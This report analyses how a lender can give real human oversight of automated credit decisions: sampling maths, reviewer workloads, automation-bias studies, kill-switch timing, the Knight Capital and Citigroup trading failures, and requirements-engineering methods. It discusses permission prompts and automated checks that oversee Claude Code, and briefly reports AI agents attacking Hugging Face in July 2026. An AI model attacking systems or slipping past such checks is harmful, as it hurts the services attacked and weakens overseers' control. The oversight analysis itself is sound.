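Random sampling serves a different purpose, which is to detect faults that recur across decisions. Suppose a fault affects a share p of all decisions, and staff draw n decisions at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the sample contains at least one affected decision is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects 0.1% of decisions, a 95% chance requires n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, which is 2,995, or about 3,000. When p is small, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 ÷ p.

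Reviewing 3,000 files a day at ten minutes each takes 84 reviewers. With 17 reviewers, the lender could check 600 a day and reach 3,000 in five days, but by then the fault would have affected 5,000 people. The lender could also target its sample at refusals. If all 1,000 affected decisions are refusals, they make up 1% of refusals, so a sample of 299 refusals, which takes nine reviewers, has the same 95% chance of including one. The EDPS's TechDispatch paper recommends this kind of targeting, with samples that cover different groups of people and higher sampling rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

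Sampling works for systematic faults because they repeat. Finding one file in which the software has confused monthly and annual income is enough for an engineer to start looking for the rest. A one-off error, such as a match with a stranger's debts, gives her no information about the next file. Even for a systematic fault, a daily sample of 3,000 contains on average three of the 1,000 people affected. The other 997 gain nothing until the lender traces the fault and reopens their cases, which it has to plan for separately. A sample with no faults also gives only modest reassurance. It supports 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.1%, but a rate just under 0.1% would still affect close to 1,000 people a day.

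| What people review | Cases a day | Minutes each | Reviewers | What the lender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,000,000 | 2 | 5,556 | Depth of review and an instant checkout |
| Every refusal | 100,000 | 10 | 2,778 | An instant answer for refused shoppers; any check on approvals |
| Flagged refusals (5%) | 5,000 | 10 | 139 | Errors that the flagging rule doesn't recognise |
| Contested refusals (2%) | 2,000 | 10 | 56 | People who don't ask |
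| Random sample of decisions | 3,000 | 10 | 84 | Protection for almost every individual |

Each figure in the table is a minimum because it assumes that reviewers are fully utilised. The last three options complement each other, and a lender that used all three would need 279 reviewers, about a tenth of the number needed to review every refusal. The lender can't drop contested review, because the legal right belongs to the individual.

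### Whether reviewers notice the errors

All of this assumes that a reviewer who opens a faulty file will see the fault. Recent experiments give reason to doubt it.

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, so a programmer may answer dozens of requests in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and an earlier article from the company gave 93%. Neither figure alone shows that users approve carelessly, because careful people would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The same caution applies to VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. TechDispatch cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

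Testing whether people read permission prompts requires planting an error. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

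Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why an automated check would replace most of the prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates compare different people. Still, the rate fell steeply, which bears directly on the lender's question of how detection changes as the number of reviews grows. In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed and only 3% of individual commands. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but the gap is also consistent with people looking harder at a few substantial questions than at many small ones.

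The automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. For finding obvious errors at volume, a lender may well be right to buy a better filter instead of using reviewers. But a filter wouldn't satisfy a shopper's right to have a person reconsider her case, and Anthropic itself warned that the automated check was no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

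The Joint Research Centre's experiment with professionals in human resources and banking is closer to the lender's business. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to repay. They then trained models on the results. A "generic" model included gender and nationality in its inputs, and a "fair" model left them out.

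Then 1,411 professionals chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if an applicant they picked did well. 460 worked alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair model and 477 saw those from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants who used the generic model followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair model's. Participants who worked without a model somewhat favoured women, but those who used the generic model were biased against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

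Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it uncritically.

The experiment gave participants only twelve choices and didn't vary the workload, so it doesn't prove that overloaded reviewers fail, though it is sometimes cited for that. The result is arguably worse for the lender than evidence about overload would be, because people failed to correct a discriminatory system even with plenty of time. The related finding that staff put their company's interests before fairness is based on much less evidence, from interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants.

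Other research finds people relying on the machine too much. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though this figure does not measure how often they were wrong.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana et al., 2026), a critique of vague claims about a "human in the loop", cites a review of more than a hundred studies which found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse where the AI was already better than the person, and to do better than either alone where it wasn't. For the lender, this suggests giving reviewers cases where they can learn something the model doesn't know, for instance by phoning an applicant whose income has just changed.

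Since people can err in both directions, the lender has to measure how well its own reviewers perform. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to do this. A checklist covers items such as whether staff have had training and whether a stop button exists. It is cheap, but an arrangement that doesn't work can pass it. In an empirical test, the tester gives overseers faulty outputs and counts how many they catch. This costs more and requires people who know how to run experiments.

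Airport security software projects images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she missed one. The lender could similarly add invented applications with known errors to the review queue. It could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's, which TechDispatch suggests as a way to reduce automation bias.

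Planted errors work only where everyone agrees what an error is. A misread income qualifies, but a refusal that some people would call unfair may not. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the unbiased outcome is often unclear in such cases. They conclude that for now only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has occurred or that an oversight arrangement is prone to it. The lender's tests are useful partly because they would give an expert evidence to draw on.

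The result of such a test changes the sampling calculation. If reviewers notice a fault with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With the testers' rate of 13.6%, a sample of 3,000 files has a 34% chance of revealing the fault instead of 95%, and restoring the 95% would take about 22,000 files. Credit reviewers may do far better than programmers in the middle of a task, but the lender shouldn't assume they will notice every fault.

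The minutes allowed per case should also come from testing. Naito recommends plotting error rates against daily workload and setting the limit below the point where errors begin to rise. If the lender's reviewers need fifteen minutes a file to stay reliable, the lender will need 84 people rather than 56 to review contested refusals.

### What courts treat as token review

A reviewer who confirms every automated decision creates a legal problem as well as a practical one. In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

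The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and argued that its software only raised the suspicion, while employees on a specialist team made the decision. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court held that the human involvement Uber had shown was not much more than a purely symbolic act. The deactivations therefore counted as automated decisions, and Uber owed the drivers an explanation of the logic behind them. In the Ola case, the court likewise required the company to explain automated processes that affected drivers, including a score for the probability of fraud.

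The Uber ruling depended on evidence that human review made a real difference. Uber could name a team and a procedure, but it couldn't persuade the court that the team's work had that effect. The lender would be in a weak position if it had 56 people confirm 100,000 refusals a day, because anyone could calculate that each refusal gets only twelve seconds. Records of time spent, decisions changed and planted errors caught would be much stronger evidence than an organisation chart.

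No override rate is enough on its own to show that human review is working. A reviewer who changes 3% of refusals may be rubber-stamping a bad system or properly checking a good one. The rate is informative when read alongside the results of planted errors, which show whether the reviewer corrects decisions that need changing.

### Volume as a design choice

The calculations so far assume one million decisions a day, and a regulator may reply that the lender chose that number. The same formula can also give the daily volume that a fixed number of reviewers can handle. A hundred reviewers with 360 minutes each can give ten minutes to 3,600 refusals, which corresponds to 36,000 purchases a day. A lender that wanted a person to confirm every refusal could launch in a few shops at that volume and expand as it hired.

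The lender is also choosing to make a fresh decision for every purchase. It could instead assess each customer once and set a credit limit. If a limit covered ten purchases on average, the software would make 100,000 decisions a day. At the same refusal rate, 10,000 of those would be refusals, and reviewing them all would take 278 people.

The business side can fairly object that a launch in a few shops may not cover its fixed costs, and that a standing limit commits the lender to larger sums on older information. The regulator's reply doesn't oblige the lender to stay small, but it does show that whether review is impossible depends on the volume the lender plans to handle.

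Naito generalizes this reply into a proposal to cap what enters review. Naito reasons that if the review workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while the institution adds a fixed number of reviewers, the workload will eventually exceed their capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. At 30% annual growth, doubling the staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of incoming work is much more effective.

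The proposed design has three parts. A score estimates how much work each submission will cause from things a computer can count, such as pages or patent claims. A cap fixes the total reviewer hours in each period, and unfinished work carries over to the next. Submissions that exceed the ordinary limits can still enter the queue, but only if the submitter accepts a burden that a rich submitter can't simply pay to avoid. Naito gives the example of a supervised wait of several hours in an office, with identity checks at the start and end, but doesn't recommend adopting it in that form.

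The cap keeps reviewers within set hours, so each case can still get proper attention, but it doesn't stop the backlog from growing. If demand keeps rising, either the wait lengthens without limit or the institution admits an ever smaller share of cases. Naito presents openness as the advantage, because the institution has to ration review by stated rules that people can contest instead of letting its quality decline unnoticed.

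In a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. If submitters learned to get round the score within about six years, the design beat ordinary hiring in fewer than half of the runs. No field data support these results, and the paper describes its central inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis.

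The proposal also only partly fits the lender. Naito limits it to fields where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices and academic journals, and excludes caseloads that the institution controls. The lender decides which shops it serves, so it can control its purchases directly, without a scoring system.

Contested refusals are a better match. Anyone the software refuses can object, and an AI assistant can write the objection in seconds. If objections grew by 30% a year, a team of 66 would use up its spare capacity in about eight months.

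Yet contests are the only flow the lender may not restrict this way. Naito concedes that a cap is much harder to justify when access is a right rather than a service. Making refused shoppers wait in an office before a person looks at their case would defeat the purpose of the right to human intervention.

The cap should apply to the automated decisions that produce the contests. A team sized for 2,000 contests a day can support 100,000 refusals if 2% of people object, but only 40,000 if 5% do. At the lender's refusal rate, the higher contest rate would reduce the purchases it can process from a million a day to 400,000. The lender could make the cap a launch condition, with the permitted volume tied to the measured contest rate and the number of trained reviewers. It would also have to decide in advance what the checkout does when volume reaches the limit.

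## Testing the claim that a kill switch is too slow

A regulator who calls the lender's kill switch too slow is making a claim that the lender can test with even less arithmetic than it needed for the reviewers. The stopping time has three parts:

stopping time = detection + decision + execution

Detection lasts from the start of the fault until a person or a monitoring program notices it. Decision lasts until someone, or an automatic rule, orders a halt. Execution lasts until the system has stopped doing harm. The exposure follows from the total:

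exposure = harm per second × stopping time

Suppose a faulty update makes the lender's software open a second loan for every purchase it approves. The lender approves about ten purchases a second and each loan is €100, so it wrongly lends about €1,000 a second. An analyst notices the jump in payments after 60 seconds, spends 240 seconds checking the figures and phoning a manager, and takes another 30 seconds to log in and halt the system. The stopping time is 330 seconds and the exposure is €330,000. An automatic rule that detects the jump in five seconds and halts the system one second later would limit the exposure to €6,000.

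Recording the three parts separately helps, because engineers who hear that a switch is too slow may build a faster one. Cutting execution from 30 seconds to one would save €29,000. Letting the analyst halt the system without phoning anyone could save most of the €240,000 that the lender loses while she decides.

The formula assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate, but the rate rises if fraudsters discover a fault and tell others. If it rises steadily from zero, exposure grows with the square of the stopping time, so halving the time cuts exposure to a quarter.

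Other faults do harm so slowly that the speed of the switch hardly matters. A model that treats monthly incomes as annual ones and wrongly refuses 1,000 people a day affects one person every 86 seconds. The analyst's decision and its execution together take 270 seconds, so replacing her with an instant automatic halt would spare about three people. Finding the fault a day sooner through sampling would spare 1,000, so the money would be better spent on sampling.

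Detection can also take longer than the harm. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it had ended, when even an instant kill switch could not have shortened it.

### Limits and holds

Two changes to the lender's design would reduce the exposure without hurrying the analyst.

One is a cumulative limit, which halts the system once a running total reaches a set amount. The lender's software could compare the money it pays out with the value of the purchases it has approved, and halt when the gap reaches €20,000. In the example the gap grows by €1,000 a second, so the limit triggers after 20 seconds. Executing the halt takes another second, so the lender loses €21,000. If the fault produced one wrongful loan a second instead of ten, the limit would take 200 seconds to trigger,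 but the loss would be about the same, at €20,100.

The limit can stop a fault that nobody understands, but only if the fault shows up in the total. If the software started approving people who couldn't repay, payments would still match approvals and this limit would never trigger. The lender would need another limit, such as one on the value of loans approved for people with low scores.

The other change is a hold. The lender tells the shopper at once that she has the loan, but waits ten minutes before paying the shop. When the analyst halts the system after 330 seconds, the oldest wrongful loan still has 270 seconds of its hold left. All 3,300 wrongful loans are pending, and the lender can cancel them without losing any money. With a hold, the formula becomes:

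exposure = harm per second × (stopping time − hold), or zero if the hold is longer

This works only if the switch also stops pending payments. If it just prevents new decisions, the 3,300 payments go out as their holds expire, and the lender loses €330,000 even though it halted the system in time.

| Arrangement | How long the fault runs | Wrongly paid out | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
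| A person halts the system | 330 seconds | €330,000 | An analyst who is watching |
| An automatic rule halts it | 6 seconds | €6,000 | A rule that recognises the fault |
| A €20,000 cumulative limit halts it | 21 seconds | €21,000 | A fault that shows up in the total |
| A person halts it, with a ten-minute hold | 330 seconds | Nothing | A switch that also stops pending payments |

A hold would keep back about €625,000 owed to shops at any moment, and a shop that sells downloads will have delivered the goods before the money arrives. The hold also would not help a shopper whom the software wrongly refuses, because she leaves the checkout straight away.

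The lender should set the length of the hold by its slow halts, not its average halt. Suppose that in ten drills, nine halts take 330 seconds each and one takes half an hour because nobody answers the phone. The average is 477 seconds, comfortably within the hold, but a half-hour halt in a real fault would still cost €1.2 million.

### How machine safety trades time for distance

A standard way to protect factory workers from a machine that stops slowly is to detect them farther from it. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams that halts a machine when someone breaks one of them. The worker keeps moving while the machine slows down, so the curtain has to stand far enough away. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the third edition of the international standard ISO 13855, gives methods for calculating that distance. Industrial Technology's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning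 of safeguards* describes the aim as ending any dangerous movement before any part of the body can reach the danger point.

The formula in the current edition appears in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres and must be at least 100. K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches, and T is the response time of the whole system, from detection to standstill. D<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them, and Z covers further allowances such as measurement error.

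*3D detection zone* (2026), by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the example of a robot guarded by a camera system. A person walking at 1,600 mm a second covers 480 mm in the 0.3 seconds the system takes to stop the robot. DGUV adds 388 mm for a forearm and an outstretched hand, 50 mm for uncertainty about the person's position, and 55 mm because the camera may miss anything smaller, for a total of 973 mm.

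If the system took a second longer to respond, the distance would have to grow by 1,600 mm, to about 2.6 metres. Poor detection also requires more distance. A camera that reliably detects only objects of 70 mm or more could let a whole arm through unnoticed, so the distance rises to 1,450 mm even though the robot stops as fast as before.

The lender's hold serves the same purpose as this distance. ISO 13855 doesn't apply to credit software, but it is a useful precedent when someone insists that a stop must be instant. It shows that a slow stop can be acceptable if the designer puts enough distance between the fault and the harm. A lender that cites it should be ready to say how long its hold is and what margin it has added for error.

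The precedent has a limit that also applies to lending. ISO (2024) does not cover hazards that a machine emits, such as ejected parts and fumes. Keeping a worker's hand away from a blade for longer doesn't protect her from a part that flies across the room. Similarly, a refusal reaches the shopper as soon as the software issues it, so the lender needs some other way to protect shoppers from wrongful refusals.

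### What trading rules require

Financial regulators have had to decide how quickly firms must be able to stop trading software, because it can lose large sums in minutes. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires them to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

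Under Article 16, monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Exchanges face the same deadline under *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. After an alert, the firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible", which, according to a recital, depends on a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. The rules therefore set a fixed time limit for detection but not for a person's decision.

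Automatic limits make up for some of that openness. Firms must block orders whose price, value or volume is out of range. They must also count how often a trading strategy has run, and the system must switch itself off after a set number of repetitions until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This places the human decision at the restart, when delay no longer adds wrongful trades. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

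Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act has no such deadline, but a lender whose monitoring takes a minute should expect to hear the comparison.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to the markets. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Because the rule aims to keep bad orders from reaching the market, speed alone doesn't make a halt compliant if it begins after those orders have gone out.

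### Knight Capital, 2012

The SEC issued that order against Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, including that the halt took 45 minutes.

Knight's order router took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had filled the original. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had formerly activated Power Peg, so on 1 August the eighth server began running the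 old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so did not stop.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before it lost any money.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit. The monitoring screen didn't display it, and lagged when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

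In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost over $460 million on them, or roughly $170,000 a second. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so a control that enforced the account's $2 million limit might have triggered within about a second. This estimate is rough because the rate varied and the account held other positions, but even a control that took a hundred times as long would have halted the orders within two minutes.

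Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. Its $12 million penalty was the first under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

The lender's analyst could make the same mistake as Knight's technicians. She should use her 240 seconds to decide whether to stop the system, and look for the cause after it has halted. She also shouldn't treat undoing the latest update as a halt, since the older version may be the faulty one.

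### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm made a far larger error than Knight's, and automatic controls contained most of it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the times almost to the second.

The trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the screen multiplied the quantity by minus one instead of by the unit price. The one field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

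At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all without reading the whole list. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK regulator of large banks and investment firms, said in its *Final Notice* (2024) that traders could easily click through these pop-ups. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. Another box then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". After the system rejected seven more orders, $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day.

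In the first six seconds, 284 alerts about oversized orders appeared on a monitoring screen. The team that usually watched it was on leave, and the covering team didn't escalate the alerts. As European share prices fell, the covering team phoned trading desks and checked newswires to find out what was moving the market. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the incident had ended. The trader noticed something wrong at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

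Stopping took 13 minutes and 50 seconds. The trader took about ten minutes to notice the error and three and a half to decide on the cancellation and carry it out. The first alerts had appeared within seconds, so faster alerts would have saved almost no time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of AI agents that work together. Ordinary trading software gave Citigroup's monitors 284 alerts in six seconds.

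Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. The damage would have been much worse without automatic controls, which suspended a further $163 billion of orders while they were executing. The selling algorithm also limited the damage, although nobody had chosen it as a safeguard. It was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled the order.

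The lender could also have slowed the harm by releasing its faulty update to 1% of purchases first. The fault would then have paid out €10 a second, and the lender would have lost €3,300 by the time the analyst halted it after 330 seconds. The EU trading rules similarly require a firm to set limits on the number and value of orders before it deploys a new algorithm.

Citigroup's main omission was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which would have cancelled the whole order. Its New York desk had had one since 2013. The two UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The case gives the lender a reason to be careful about counting a warning as part of its kill switch. A warning that the operator can dismiss only starts the decision phase, and the operator may then make the wrong decision.

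### False halts

Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when the firm raised it to 15% because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic. Nobody reviewed the new threshold for two years. On the day of the error the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at the old threshold.

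Companies have good reason to dislike false halts, and a rule that looks accurate can cause many of them. A rule that checks the lender's payments every five seconds runs 17,280 times a day. If it wrongly triggers once in every 10,000 checks, it halts the checkout almost twice a day. To limit false halts to one a month, it could wrongly trigger only about once in every 500,000 checks.

The lender can work out how many false halts it should tolerate. If it earns €2 on each approved purchase and needs ten minutes to recover from a false halt, it loses 6,250 purchases, or €12,500, each time. In a real fault, an automatic halt saves €324,000 compared with a halt by the analyst. The automatic halt is therefore worth having if it causes fewer than about 26 false halts for each real fault it stops. A rule that triggers wrongly almost twice a day causes about 630 false halts a year, which is far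 too many if there is only one real fault a year.

This calculation leaves out how staff react. DGUV warns that a badly shaped detection zone stops the machine when nobody is in danger, which gives workers an incentive to bypass the safeguard. It also found in its studies that some operators accept setting off the system as long as this doesn't slow their work much. At the lender, an engineer might similarly raise a threshold on a busy Friday and forget to lower it. The lender could require a second person to approve any such change and give each one an expiry date.

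What the lender measures matters as much as the threshold. A limit on total payments would probably trigger during the November sales, when shoppers buy more. The gap between payments and approvals should stay near zero however busy the shops are, so the lender can set a tight limit on it without many false halts. The lender could also let a less certain signal extend the hold on payments while the analyst investigates. A false alarm would then delay some payments to shops but wouldn't lose the lender any sales.

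### Safe states for credit decisions

A robot that stops moving usually does no further harm. Stopping in the middle of a transaction is more complicated, so the EU trading rules require firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have other arrangements for managing open orders and positions. The AI Act doesn't define a safe state for lending, so the lender has to choose one.

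The lender's simplest option is to refuse every application during a halt, which protects its money but moves the harm to shoppers. In an hour at average volume, it would refuse about 41,700 applications, including 37,500 that the software would have approved. It would be making wrongful refusals at the same rate as the faulty update made wrongful loans. A blanket refusal by software may also count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the lender could face thousands of contested refusals just after an incident.

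Putting applications in a queue avoids the refusals, but reviewers can't clear the queue by hand. The 66 reviewers who handle contested refusals can finish 2,376 files a day, so one hour's queue would take them more than two weeks. The queued applications would have to go back through the repaired software or expire with an invitation to apply again. For a small purchase, it may be better to tell the shopper that credit is temporarily unavailable, record no decision against her, and let her pay another way. This is a minor nuisance for someone buying shoes who has a bank card, but someone with no savings who needs to replace a broken fridge would still go without one.

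A simpler set of rules could keep part of the service running. The lender might keep approving small loans for customers who have repaid several before, and pause all other applications. It would have to test these rules as thoroughly as the main model, and retest them as the surrounding software changes. Knight's losses came from old code that nobody had retested, and a backup that runs only in emergencies can easily go untested too.

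The safe state also depends on the fault. If the software is granting wrongful loans, the lender needs to stop paying them out. If it is wrongly refusing people, stopping payouts doesn't help, and the lender needs to stop issuing refusals. The switch should therefore be able to stop payouts and refusals separately, and to stop one version of the model without stopping the others. It should keep repayments and customer service running, because borrowers who can't make a payment during a halt might be charged late fees for the lender's error.

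When the analyst halts the system after 330 seconds, the hold contains the 3,300 wrongful loans and about 6,250 sound ones from the past ten minutes. A switch that cancels every pending loan would also take credit away from the 6,250 shoppers who have already been told they have it. Freezing the payments avoids this if the software has labelled each loan well enough for staff to pick out the duplicates and release the rest.

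## Finding a design that gives equivalent protection

Reviewing contested refusals settles one of the lender's two disputes, and holding payments for ten minutes settles the other. The lender still has to combine both measures in one design that the engineers can build and the lawyers can defend.

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do before anyone builds it. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) describes a method for resolving conflicts between requirements. Designers find the exact circumstances in which two requirements cannot both hold, then change the circumstances, a requirement, or who carries it out.

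### The condition that makes two goals incompatible

People on a project seldom contradict each other outright. More often, according to van Lamsweerde's later overview, *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, their goals are compatible until some particular combination of circumstances arises, which he calls the boundary condition. Let G<sub>1</sub> to G<sub>n</sub> be the goals, Dom the known facts about the setting, and B a set of circumstances. B is a boundary condition if it passes three tests:

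- Dom, B and all the goals together are contradictory.
- Leaving out any one goal removes the contradiction.
- B can actually happen.

Requiring every goal to be necessary to the contradiction keeps irrelevant complaints out of the dispute, and requiring that B can happen rules out conflicts that could never occur.

Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a scientific journal that wants to keep its reviewers anonymous and also to send authors each review exactly as written. These goals conflict when the journal asks the only well-known French expert in a field to write a review, because typically French mistakes in the English could reveal who wrote it. The journal could avoid the conflict by choosing another reviewer, or weaken the second goal by letting an editor correct the English.

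Another example comes from the San Francisco area's BART trains. While a train accelerates, the control system must not command a speed that exceeds the train's actual speed by more than a safe margin, which depends on the distance to the next obstacle. For passengers' comfort, the commanded speed must also be more than 7 mph above the actual speed. The two goals conflict whenever the safe margin is 7 mph or less. Van Lamsweerde then keeps the safety goal and suspends the comfort goal.

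Ranking the goals was easy for the trains, because a crash is worse than a jolt. The method produces options but leaves the ranking to the people involved. It helps them see what they can negotiate by separating descriptions of the world from prescriptions about what the system should do. The checkout's two-second limit, for example, is a prescription, even if an engineer presents it as a fact. The statement that a careful review takes ten minutes is a description, so the lender can't change it by negotiating.

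Asking why someone wants a requirement also helps. If a lender's compliance team insists that a person check every refusal, the aim may be to ensure that anyone refused can have a person reconsider the decision. The lender can do that without having a person check every refusal.

### Why lawyers and engineers talk past each other

The method works only if both sides tell each other their goals, and interviews suggest that they often don't. For *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that*, Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten software developers, ten privacy experts and ten team coordinators, such as product managers. Nineteen of the twenty developers and experts said they often had no direct contact with each other. Requirements usually passed in one direction, from the expert through a coordinator to the developer.

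Seven of the developers were responsible for meeting privacy requirements without knowing the rules or concepts well. Developers wanted concrete steps, but the experts often lacked the technical knowledge to provide them. Six experts said developers saw them as a disruption, and one reported being "always seen as the blocker".

When the researchers asked about privacy, five developers brought up security measures such as encryption, which keep attackers out but don't stop the company itself from misusing data. Similarly, if a lawyer asks for human oversight, one of the lender's engineers may build a monitoring dashboard because she knows how to build one, but the dashboard won't help a shopper who wants the lender to reverse its refusal.

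Managers also disagree about what "oversight" means. For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten executives from airlines, hotels, banks and retailers in Spain between March and May 2023. Some took the word to mean making decisions, while others took it to mean monitoring or handling exceptions. He had to introduce a shared vocabulary before he could compare their answers.

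Both studies are small. Horstmann and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website, and about half of the developers they invited declined, so those who took part may care more about privacy than most developers do. Only the banking executives in the Spanish study were responsible for applications that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The studies can't show how common these misunderstandings are, but they describe them well enough for the lender to guard against them.

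One coordinator told Horstmann and colleagues that a ten-word legal question often had to be split into five or six simpler ones. The lender's lawyers could likewise split the right to human intervention into requirements an engineer can build and test, such as "a reviewer can open any refusal, see the data behind it and reverse it" and "the shopper gets an answer within three days". Someone must then run the tests, but checking finished software against the privacy requirements wasn't standard practice at the interviewees' companies. One developer had never seen a proper assessment after a system was built, even at large organisations.

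### Applying the method to the lender

Suppose the lender promises that a person will answer every contested refusal within three days, and the business side will pay for 66 reviewers, who can finish 2,376 files a day. The boundary condition is therefore a sustained flow of more than 2,376 contests a day. With 100,000 refusals a day, that happens if slightly under 2.4% of people object. The lender estimates that 2% will, so it should expect the condition to arise at some point.

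The lender can try to avoid the condition that leads to the conflict by capping the number of purchases it handles. But contests arrive after the refusals that cause them, so a cap that starts once the promise has failed is too late. For conflicts that build up over time, van Lamsweerde describes a variant that ends the underlying condition before the conflict becomes inevitable.

A queue of 7,128 files would take the team three days. If 5% of people objected, the queue would grow by 2,624 files a day. A cap on purchases that starts when the queue reaches one day's work, or 2,376 files, would leave the lender about 1.8 days to cut volume before the queue reached three days' work. The lender would have to cut to about 475,000 purchases a day by removing the credit option in some shops and letting shoppers pay another way.

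The lender can weaken its three-day promise, but Article 12 of the GDPR still requires a controller to tell people, without undue delay and normally within a month, what it has done about a request for human intervention. The lender can't weaken the right to human intervention itself.

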